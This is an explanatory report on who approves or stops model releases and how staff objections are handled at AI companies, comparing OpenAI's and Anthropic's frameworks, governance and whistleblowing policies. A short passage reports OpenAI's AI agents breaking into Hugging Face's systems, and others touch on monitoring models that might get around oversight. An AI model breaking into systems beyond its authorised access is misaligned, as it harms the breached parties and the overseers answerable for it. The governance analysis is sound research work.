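# Measuring who decides and who can object inside AI companies

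## What are decision rights and dissent in an AI company?

A decision right is the recognised power to propose, approve, veto, carry out or review a particular decision. In AI companies, the decision right that matters most to outsiders is release authority, the power to approve or refuse making a model available outside the company. Dissent is an objection by staff to a decision, raised either inside the company or in public. The two are linked because an employee who thinks a model is dangerous can rarely stop its release alone, so the objection has to reach somebody with the power to act on it.

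Most decisions and objections inside an AI company happen out of public view. Outsiders can read the company's charter and its safety framework (its published rules for assessing severe risks from its models and acting on the results). Sometimes they can also read its whistleblowing policy, which sets out how staff may report suspected wrongdoing or danger and how the company will protect them. Finding out whether people follow these documents when a launch date is close requires separate evidence.

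### One release, from test results to launch

In this example, an invented company has just finished training a model and plans to sell access to it in six weeks. Real companies arrange the steps differently.

The company first uses the model internally. Engineers want it for their own programming work, and the head of research switches it on for them. She could refuse, and nobody else in this company has a say. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect developers to use the most advanced systems internally before anyone outside can use them. They judged that governance of this step appeared to be absent, and proposed a team and an overseeing board to supervise it.

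Meanwhile, an evaluation team tests what the model can do, including dangerous things. One result exceeds the limit that the safety framework sets for help with cyberattacks. The team's leader could delay the launch for some days by refusing to sign the results, but she signs. A safety committee reads them and asks for a month's delay to build stronger safeguards. The head of product, who proposed the launch date, could withdraw his proposal, but he stands by it. The chief executive, who could refuse the launch, hears both sides and approves the original date. Two days before the launch, the board receives a four-page summary. The directors could order a halt or dismiss the chief executive, but they do neither. On launch day, an engineer opens access to a few customers, then to more, then to all, and could stop between any two steps. Afterwards, a monitoring team watches for misuse and can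 take the model offline.

Eight people or groups were involved in this decision. Only the safety committee asked for a delay, and it was the only one of the eight that could not impose one.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier decisions, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make a launch almost inevitable. A measure that covers only the final approval will miss them.

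### The four steps of a decision

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) splits the decision process into four steps, a standard approach in economics.

| Step | What it consists of | In the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Generating proposals | The head of product proposes a launch date |
| Ratification | Choosing which proposals go ahead | The chief executive approves it |
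| Implementation | Carrying out the approved decision | The engineer opens access |
| Monitoring | Measuring how the decision-makers performed, and rewarding them accordingly | The board reviews the chief executive |

Monitoring here means checking on the people who made a decision. It doesn't include the work of the team that watches the model for misuse, though the board may use that team's findings in its review.

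Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation together as decision management, and ratification and monitoring as decision control. They hypothesise that where decision makers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, the organisations that survive give management and control to different people. Auditors follow the same principle when they recommend that the person who sends out the bills should not also record the payments. An outsider studying an AI company can look for whether the same person holds both roles. If the chief executive of the invented company had picked the launch date, approved it, and set the safety committee's budget and pay, he would have both managed and controlled the release, whatever the committee was called.

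Fama and Jensen expect a company to have a board at the top that can hire, fire and pay senior managers and can ratify and monitor important decisions. They note that such a board depends on what people below are willing to tell it. They therefore expect large companies to let only the board dismiss top managers, especially those who sit on it, so that these managers can speak without fear of reprisal from one another. This protection does not extend to an evaluation leader three levels down.

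The theory is limited when applied to AI because it is about protecting those who carry the financial risk, who in most large companies are the shareholders. A board could pass the theory's test by ratifying every release with great care for investors, even if a bad release harmed people who own no shares.

### Formal and real authority

The directors in the example had all the powers they needed but used none of them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how that happens. Formal authority is the right to decide, which a contract, a corporate charter, custom or the law may assign. Real authority is effective control over decisions. People with formal authority can lack real authority when they know much less than the people making the proposals.

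Their model has a superior and a subordinate. The superior learns what the options are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e; both can raise their chances by working harder. An informed superior picks her own favourite. An uninformed superior approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because choosing blindly would be worse. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead. So the subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − E) × e.

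Suppose a board has a one-in-five chance (E) of properly understanding the evaluation results and management has a nine-in-ten chance (e). The board then decides in 20% of cases, management decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and nothing happens in the remaining 8%, even though the board has full formal authority in every case. How much the board loses depends on how closely its interests match management's, which the model represents as a number α between 0 and 1. Leaving aside the effort the board puts in, its expected gain is EB + (1 − E)eαB, where B is the value of the option it likes best. If α is 0.5, the gain is 0.56B, a little over half of what a fully informed board would get.

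Overload and urgency both shift real authority to subordinates, because they leave the superior less time to find things out. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. Directors who receive a four-page summary two days before a launch are in much the same position.

Two extensions of Aghion and Tirole's model are relevant to AI companies. In the first, a subordinate may start an activity without permission and the superior may stop it later, but stopping it causes a loss. A rational superior steps in only when continuing would cause a larger loss, and lets smaller mistakes run. The right to approve an AI model before launch is therefore different from the right to withdraw it afterwards, even if the same person holds both. In the second extension, a subordinate whose aims differ enough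 from the superior's does better by withholding information, because an informed superior might overrule him. So giving a board the final decision does not by itself ensure that it gets the facts. These results are theoretical, and Aghion and Tirole say that only more thorough empirical work could settle whether the predictions hold.

### Advice, notification, veto and override

People inside a company can have a say in a release in several ways, which company documents can fail to distinguish when they use words such as "oversight" or "review". Advice is a view that the decision-maker may disregard. Notification is weaker than advice, since a person or body is told of the decision, before or after it takes effect, but gains no power over it. A veto stops the process until its holder lifts it. An override is a higher authority's decision to proceed despite a safety body's advice or refusal.

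In the invented company, the safety committee gave advice and the chief executive overrode it. The board's case is less clear, because its members had the formal power to halt the launch but were in practice only notified of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues use a strict test that counts the power to stop a system, but not recommending a stop, requesting a delay or publishing concerns. This test is right for a veto but too strict for influence in general, since good advice often works, and a veto that the chief executive can override may still cause a week's delay and leave a written record.

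Counting vetoes is a poor way to tell whether someone has a real power to veto. A year without any might mean that nobody proposed anything reckless, perhaps because they knew it would be vetoed, or that whoever held the power was afraid to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, and want each company to record whether it accepted, overrode or ignored every objection. No evidence yet shows how well such records would work in an AI company, and a company that keeps its own records has an interest in what they show.

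### Kinds of dissent

The timing of an objection matters most, because once a decision has been made, an objection can at best get it reversed, which may be difficult or impossible after customers have the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of a subtle failure in which staff raise a real challenge but the company logs it only after the event. The record then shows that somebody listened, but not that the objection could have changed the decision.

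Reporting a breach differs from disagreeing because it means claiming that somebody broke a law, a contract or the company's own rules. The evaluation leader who thinks the launch is unwise has a breach to report only if the safety framework forbids the chief executive to proceed above the cyberattack limit. A whistleblowing policy that covers only suspected violations would therefore not protect her if the framework allows the launch, although her worry about the model is the same either way. She could then face retaliation, meaning punishment for raising a concern, such as dismissal or demotion. By contrast, on the Toyota production line, which Rosenbacke and colleagues hold up as a model, any worker may pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it.

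Resignation is the hardest form of dissent to interpret because it may have several causes at once, and it also removes a critic from the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, stayed, and put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent. Both men spoke under their own names, and neither statement, as the paper describes it, was an objection to a particular release. A measure that counted only resignations would miss Hubinger's dissent.

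### What a measure needs

To measure decision rights or dissent, researchers first define a concept, such as "the safety committee's real authority over releases". Nobody can observe authority directly, so they then choose indicators, which are single observable items that a rater can score. One indicator might be the share of the committee's objections in the past year that were followed by a change to the launch date or the safeguards.

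Validity is how well an indicator tracks the concept, and reliability is how consistently repeated measurements give the same answer. One form of reliability is agreement between independent raters who score the same evidence. A measure can be reliable without being valid, as when two raters count the pages of a safety framework and get the same number, which doesn't show who makes decisions.

### Central banks: the statute and the governor's chair

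Economists who tried to measure how far a central bank can resist its government had to deal with the gap between law and practice. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) measured the two separately. To measure the law, they read the banking laws of up to 72 countries over four decades and scored 16 features from 0 to 1, deliberately ignoring what they knew about how the law worked in practice. One feature was who has the final word in a dispute. A bank scored 1 if it prevailed on matters the law defined as its objectives, 0.2 if the executive prevailed subject to due process and a possible protest by the bank, and 0 if the executive had unconditional priority. This is an anchored scale, meaning that a description of the evidence defines each level, and it distinguishes an override the bank can contest from one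 it cannot.

To measure what happened in practice, they counted how often the bank's governor changed. A government that replaces governors often can pick compliant ones, and a governor who expects to leave before the next election has little reason to plan past it. They also sent specialists a questionnaire and got usable answers for 23 countries. To find out who had the final word in practice, they asked whether any dispute had clearly ended in the bank's favour.

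Argentina shows how far practice can depart from the law. The law gave the central bank governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Actual terms averaged about one year between 1950 and 1989. Argentina still scored 0.40 on the legal index of central bank independence for the 1980s, above the median of roughly one third.

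Across all countries, the rank correlation between the legal index of central bank independence and governor turnover was zero to three decimal places. In industrial countries, stronger laws went with lower inflation. In developing countries, the legal index did not predict inflation, but high turnover went with high inflation. When Cukierman and colleagues broke down the industrial-country result, they found that limits on lending to the government accounted for all of it. The clauses on appointing the governor, making policy and stating objectives added nothing significant. This is relevant to scoring AI companies by their committee charters, because the provisions that mattered were concrete prohibitions.

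The turnover measure has faults, which its inventors point out. A subservient governor may keep the job for decades, so low turnover is weak evidence of independence. High inflation is also a cause of turnover, not only a result, because it discredits the bank and leads to governors losing their jobs. Similarly, a safety chief's long tenure at an AI company could be a sign of influence or of obedience.

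### Plant managers: how much may you spend without asking?

The other precedent measures decision rights inside firms. For *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) interviewed plant managers at almost 4,000 medium-sized manufacturers in 12 countries. They asked how much each manager could invest without prior authorisation from headquarters. The answer is a sum of money, which leaves little room for flattering descriptions. They scored three further questions, on hiring, new products and marketing, from 1 (headquarters takes every decision) to 5 (the plant manager has real authority). They then put the four answers on a common scale and averaged them.

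If a manager said that a decision was his but needed approval from headquarters, the interviewers asked how often headquarters approved. They scored the answer 4 if headquarters never refused and 3 if it approved about 80% of the time. The answer gave evidence of the manager's real authority, which the formal approval requirement alone would not show. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firm's finances.

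To test reliability, the team returned to 72 firms and had a different interviewer speak to a different manager at a different plant. The two sets of scores had a moderate correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be perfect, though some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between plants. To test validity, they compared country averages with an older index of how employees perceive and prefer hierarchy, and found a correlation of 0.80.

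The main finding was that firms headquartered in regions where more people say most others can be trusted gave their plant managers more autonomy. The link was stronger where the chief executive worked at a different site. Overall it was modest. A one-standard-deviation rise in trust went with a rise of 0.15 standard deviations in autonomy, and about half that after the researchers allowed for country, industry and other differences.

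The questions would need little change for an AI company. An interviewer could ask a safety lead how long she may delay a launch without anyone's permission, and how often the chief executive has refused her requests for a delay. The statistical methods would be harder to apply. Bloom and colleagues studied thousands of firms, so errors could average out, and Cukierman and colleagues could check their scores against inflation, which is publicly reported. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and nobody publishes a yearly figure for releases that should not have happened.

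## Who can approve or stop a release, according to company documents?

Most leading AI developers publish a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists nine elements that these frameworks share. One is a set of conditions under which a company would halt development. Another is accountability, which covers plans for oversight inside and outside the company to make sure it follows its own policy. METR adds that each policy takes its own approach to managing risk, so two companies can both promise oversight but give the power to refuse a release to very different people.

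The comparison below covers OpenAI and Anthropic because each has a body above its executives with some responsibility for safety. OpenAI's is a board committee, and Anthropic's is an independent trust that elects most of the company's directors. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also publish frameworks but are not included.

### OpenAI: advisers, leadership and board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. Version 2 dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI set out to rewrite the framework in August 2026. Under version 2, OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, helping them carry out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

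Each capability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing risks, and OpenAI commits not to release it until safeguards sufficiently minimise those risks. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack against reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

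OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a release needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's announcement of the framework, describes the group's guidance as going to leadership for a final decision.

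The Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides whether to release. The framework permits the leadership to override the group by launching without stronger safeguards the group asked for, although OpenAI would still have to maintain that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The group is also less separate from management than its name suggests, because it consists of company leaders, and some may well run departments that want the launch. That would weaken the separation of management from control that Fama and Jensen describe.

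The Safety Advisory Group has sole authority to review and approve OpenAI's threat models. OpenAI writes one for each tracked capability, describing how it could lead to severe harm, and sets the thresholds to match. This authority may matter more than the group's advice on any single launch, because a threshold set too high would let a dangerous model through without anyone having to override anything.

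Somebody must also judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this as a holistic judgement based on all the available evidence, of which test results are only a part. The company says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is cautious, but it depends on the people making the judgement, and an outsider could not work out the result from test scores alone.

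The strictest rule in the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of Critical models until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This looks like the kind of concrete prohibition that mattered in Cukierman and colleagues' study of central bank laws. But OpenAI writes the standard that would end the halt, whereas a legislature sets a central bank's lending limit.

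### How far OpenAI's rules cover internal deployment

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the rules on internal deployment vary with the capability. A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. For a model with High biological or chemical capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For High capability in AI research, the framework lists security controls as the requirement. A rater who recorded only that the framework covers internal deployment would miss these differences.

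Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, is meant to meet legal requirements, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. However, it applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal deployment only when the risk is that a model might get around the mechanisms meant to oversee it.

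The governance framework is also vague about who approves what. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but OpenAI does not name the approver there and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment. OpenAI does promise to document why it considers the risk acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available and appropriate, outside experts. That document would be good evidence for a rater who could obtain it, because they could compare the group's recommendation with what the company did.

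On paper, European law adds a second board to the oversight of releases in the EU. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of the company's most advanced models there, and its board of directors oversees their risks for EU purposes.

### Anthropic: an officer and a Trust

Anthropic's equivalent document is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework that it first published in September 2023. The version in force in May 2025 committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, as one of several measures to implement the policy. The officer works inside the company whose releases the policy governs.

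The Long-Term Benefit Trust is outside that organisation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trustees have powers to obtain information about Anthropic's models and to appoint its directors. The powers that Anthropic lists when announcing its policy changes, and on the cover of its share prospectus, do not include approving or refusing a release.

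The Trust's powers over information are recent. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 of the policy, effective from 29 April 2026, lets the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report, the company's published assessment of the dangers from its models. Anthropic must also get the Trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers and brief the Trust regularly.

Regular briefings should make the trustees less dependent on management's recommendations. But Anthropic gives the briefings, and it may withhold information if its aims differ from the Trust's, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. An external review is a better safeguard because someone else examines the evidence. Anthropic still selects the reviewers, though, and the Trust can veto its selection.

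Risk Reports cover internal deployment as well as released models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review done before a model is used internally, and a long appendix on how the company monitors that use. It also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, of part of the risk assessment. Claude's review may catch errors, but it is not an independent check.

### Power over directors and power over releases

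The Trust's greatest power is over board appointments. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, the Trust holds Class T stock, which generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The stock carries no right to profits and no vote on other shareholder matters.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they thought dangerous, they could try to persuade the directors they had elected. If that failed, they could replace those directors, and the new majority could then order a halt or dismiss Amodei. Each step takes time, and the model might reach customers before the last one. The Trust's power is therefore much better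 suited to changing how Anthropic is run over several years than to stopping an imminent launch.

The seven co-founders hold most of the remaining power. Their jointly owned company has a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Public investors therefore cannot gain control, however many shares they buy. Each continuing founder has one vote within the jointly owned company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

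In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders will hold a separate class of stock with votes on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust controls the board majority only as long as the founders and staff do not unite against it. He also considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This is his opinion of the trustees' priorities, which the wording of their powers can neither confirm nor refute.

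Several people at Anthropic hold more than one of these roles. Dario Amodei runs the company, sits on its board and has one of the seven votes in the founders' company. His sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, states that she will also sit on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. Nasdaq-listed companies normally need independent directors for that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust, which is intended to provide independent oversight, has power over the board that makes Anthropic a "controlled company".

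The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither runs Anthropic, so the committee is more independent of management than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

The table sets out the main decision rights at the two companies. "Not stated" means that the document concerned names no one.

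| Decision | Who decides | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safeguards needed for a release (Preparedness Framework, version 2) | OpenAI's leadership | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees |
| OpenAI: threat models behind the thresholds (Preparedness Framework, version 2) | The Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI teams and outside experts supply information |
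| OpenAI: internal use of a model whose remaining risk is acceptable (Frontier Governance Framework) | Not stated | The Safety Advisory Group and outside experts advise |
| OpenAI: changes to the Frontier Governance Framework | Not stated | Senior staff propose; the legal department runs the process; two boards oversee material changes |
| Anthropic: external reviewers for a Risk Report (Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 3.2) | Anthropic selects them and the Trust approves the selection | The Trust may request the review |
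| Anthropic: most of the directors (prospectus) | The Trust | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Anthropic: the other directors (prospectus) | The founders, with 50.1% of the votes | Other voting shareholders |

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

A pause commitment goes further than a decision right because it specifies when the people who may stop a model must do so. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective from 24 February. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

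In its announcement, Anthropic described version 3.0 of the policy as a way to reinforce what had worked, improve what hadn't, and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. The company now publishes roadmaps with detailed safety goals, along with the Risk Reports. These documents give outsiders more information but don't oblige the company to stop a release.

Two weeks before the change, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Even a strict pause rule may constrain a company less than it seems to if only the company can decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

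The argument for making a pause depend on competitors is that a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. The argument against is that the exception applies when a pause is most needed, because in a close race no company has a significant lead and the pressure to cut corners is greatest. If every developer adopted the same condition, all of them could continue, each citing the others as the reason. The news outlet Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

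OpenAI's 2025 framework has a related exception, under which the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This condition is narrower than Anthropic's because a rival has to release something first, but both make a company's safety rules depend partly on what its competitors do.

In version 3.1, effective from 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. It said this was also true under version 3.0. The statement is accurate but changes little, because a company can choose to pause without a policy saying so. The earlier pledge mattered because outsiders could cite it if Anthropic did not pause.

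A company can still pause voluntarily. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that, soon after the share offering, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next round of pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, moving its start from November 2026 to January 2027. He described the delay as a precaution not prompted by any incident, and said the company might extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Anthropic also moved dozens of staff from developing new models to security, monitoring and safeguards. This is a company's statement about its own plans, but giving up development time and staff is better evidence of intent than a sentence in a policy. It is also compatible with Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow the wider race on its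 own.

### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. By then its new model, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and new monitoring was adding about 20% to computing costs.

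OpenAI had a good reason to change the rules, because an accident had shown that the old ones were inadequate. But it was also rewriting them just as a model approached the threshold at which version 2 would have required a halt to development. The extra spending on monitoring suggests that at least some of the controls became stricter. Determining whether the rules as a whole became stricter would require comparing the old halt clause with whatever replaced it.

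The next document, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and its own list a set of initial guidelines, and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. The paper set out what should be required but did not itself give anyone the power to stop a training run.

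OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, came closer to doing that. It covers three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. For internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour, and for external deployment it adds protection against large-scale misuse. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. The Safety Advisory Group may conduct its own review, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

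The November rules change internal deployment the most. They would require somebody to review the step that the head of research took alone in the invented company. How much this restrains OpenAI depends on who does the ordinary reviews and whether that person can refuse, because the Safety Advisory Group may step in but does not have to.

### Who may change the rules

A company that dislikes what its framework requires can override the framework or amend it. Amending it is less conspicuous and leaves the company in full compliance. Any measure of release authority should therefore include who can amend the framework.

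OpenAI lists who may propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework: the Safety Advisory Group, the executive leadership, the general counsel, and the heads of safety systems, preparedness, information security and compliance. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates the framework needs. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days. The passage's heading refers to an approval process, but the text does not name anyone who approves changes. Publication is the firmest requirement, although it can come up to a month after a change takes effect.

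Anthropic has published eight versions of its policy since September 2023, four of them between February and May 2026. For most revisions it also provides a copy with every change marked, so outsiders can follow the revisions even when they had no part in them.

Revisions have both strengthened and weakened the policy's checks. Version 3.2 gave the Trust new powers. Version 2.2, in May 2025, narrowed one of the company's security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The October 2024 revision followed a review of the company's own compliance, which found that Anthropic had completed a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that rushed tests are worse tests, which is plausible, and it disclosed the lapse itself. Still, the same company set the deadline, judged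 that the risk from missing it was minimal, and extended it.

The terms of the Trust have been harder to alter. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined the company's charter as it stood before the share offering. Changing the sections that protected the Trust's power to choose directors required the consent of at least 75% of the board and a special level of approval defined in the charter. The Trust's rights to briefings and external reviews are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that Anthropic revised again less than a month after adding them.

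## How well do written policies protect staff who object?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published whistleblowing policies, and both policies forbid retaliation. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI keep theirs private or release only fragments. A policy's value to an employee who thinks a launch is a mistake depends on whether it covers that objection and on who reviews it.

### Two policies compared

Anthropic's policy has the narrower scope. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the first public version, which covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It was published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who raise concerns. Staff can report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if the report concerns the officer's own conduct. The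 president also chairs the board, so such a complaint reaches a director, though not one who is independent of management. Lawbreaking and other misconduct fall under internal policies that Anthropic had not published.

A company can change what counts as a breach without editing its reporting policy. Anthropic last updated its reporting rules on 24 March 2026 but has since revised the Responsible Scaling Policy itself several times, reaching version 3.4 on 8 July.

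OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) separates misconduct, which includes breaches of law or company policy, from "AI safety concerns", meaning any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. In some cases, including retaliation, it may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation. None of these deadlines applies to AI safety concerns. For those, the Compliance team commits only to telling the employee when its review has ended, and OpenAI states that the review is not a formal investigation.

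Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have an appeal process for staff who object. Anthropic's policy scores zero for appeals and for deadlines in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds no appeal process at OpenAI.

| | Anthropic: breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern |
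|---|---|---|---|
| What staff may report | Suspected noncompliance | Possible breaches of law or company policy; workplace hazards | Any good-faith concern about harm from OpenAI's technology |
| Who receives it | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if it concerns the officer | Managers, HR, Legal, Compliance, an anonymous Integrity Line and others | Colleagues in normal discussion, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
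| Who examines it | The officer or the president takes charge of the report | An investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance and subject experts, who may pass it to leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee |
| Deadlines | None, by the Future of Life Institute's scoring | Two business days to acknowledge; 30 days for an update | None |
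| Appeal | None, by the Future of Life Institute's scoring | None | None |

### Objecting to a launch that breaks no rule

Suppose the evaluation leader in the invented company worked under OpenAI's policy and thought the launch unwise but permitted. She could report her concern, and OpenAI would have to protect her from retaliation. Compliance would then ask whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. Because the chief executive had heard from both the safety committee and the head of product, Compliance could reasonably conclude that the right people had been involved and close the matter. It could also pass her concern up to the board's safety committee, but nothing in the policy would delay the launch in the meantime, so her objection would be only advice.

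OpenAI's earlier rules gave such objections even less protection. Under its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), concerns about product launches went to the teams responsible for the subject, who might be the people the employee disagreed with. They now go to Compliance, which is an improvement. In the new policy, OpenAI also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it had good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. If so, OpenAI writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is true of most disagreements, and no company could investigate them all, but well-meaning people can debate a release thoroughly and still make the wrong decision.

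Under Anthropic's published policy, the evaluation leader could report the launch only if she suspected a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy, which was private at the time, also covered credible safety concerns that might not violate any specific policy. If it still does, that protection may be in a document outsiders cannot read. The institute also gives the published policy full marks on an item that includes reports of pressure to deploy despite worrying risks, so the published policy may cover somewhat more than its title suggests.

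Even where a policy covers an objection, retaliation can be hard to recognise. OpenAI's definition includes isolating or singling out somebody, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Employers need to be able to criticise poor work, but a bad review may also be used to punish a critic. One anonymous insider quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", though one person's expectation doesn't show how often this happens.

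OpenAI staff may go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. But OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct, and its policy describes protection for public disclosure only in an appendix for the European Union. In its 2025 survey answers, the company said its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures. It also said it used non-disparagement agreements, which forbid current or former employees to criticise the company, only where the company had also agreed not to disparage the employee.

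AIWI warns that employees can enforce a company's internal promises only if those promises explicitly create rights and the employment contract does not disclaim them. American technology companies normally employ people "at will", which gives management wide discretion to dismiss them. An employee dismissed after objecting may therefore need to rely on a statute.

### What the law adds

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recalls that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this limit in June 2024, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Koch also leads AIWI, so the article and the campaign share an author.

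California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, partly closes this gap. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, the law bars retaliation against covered employees who report to the authorities either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground does not require a broken rule, so an employee could be protected for reporting a lawful release that followed company policy, provided the danger was specific and severe enough. An employee who thought a launch was premature, or who expected harm well short of a catastrophe, could not rely on it.

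SB 53 also requires an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported. Illinois's SB 315 has parallel protections and the same duty to provide a channel. Both laws protect "covered" employees. According to AIWI, in California this means those responsible for addressing critical safety risks, which could exclude an engineer from another department who notices a problem.

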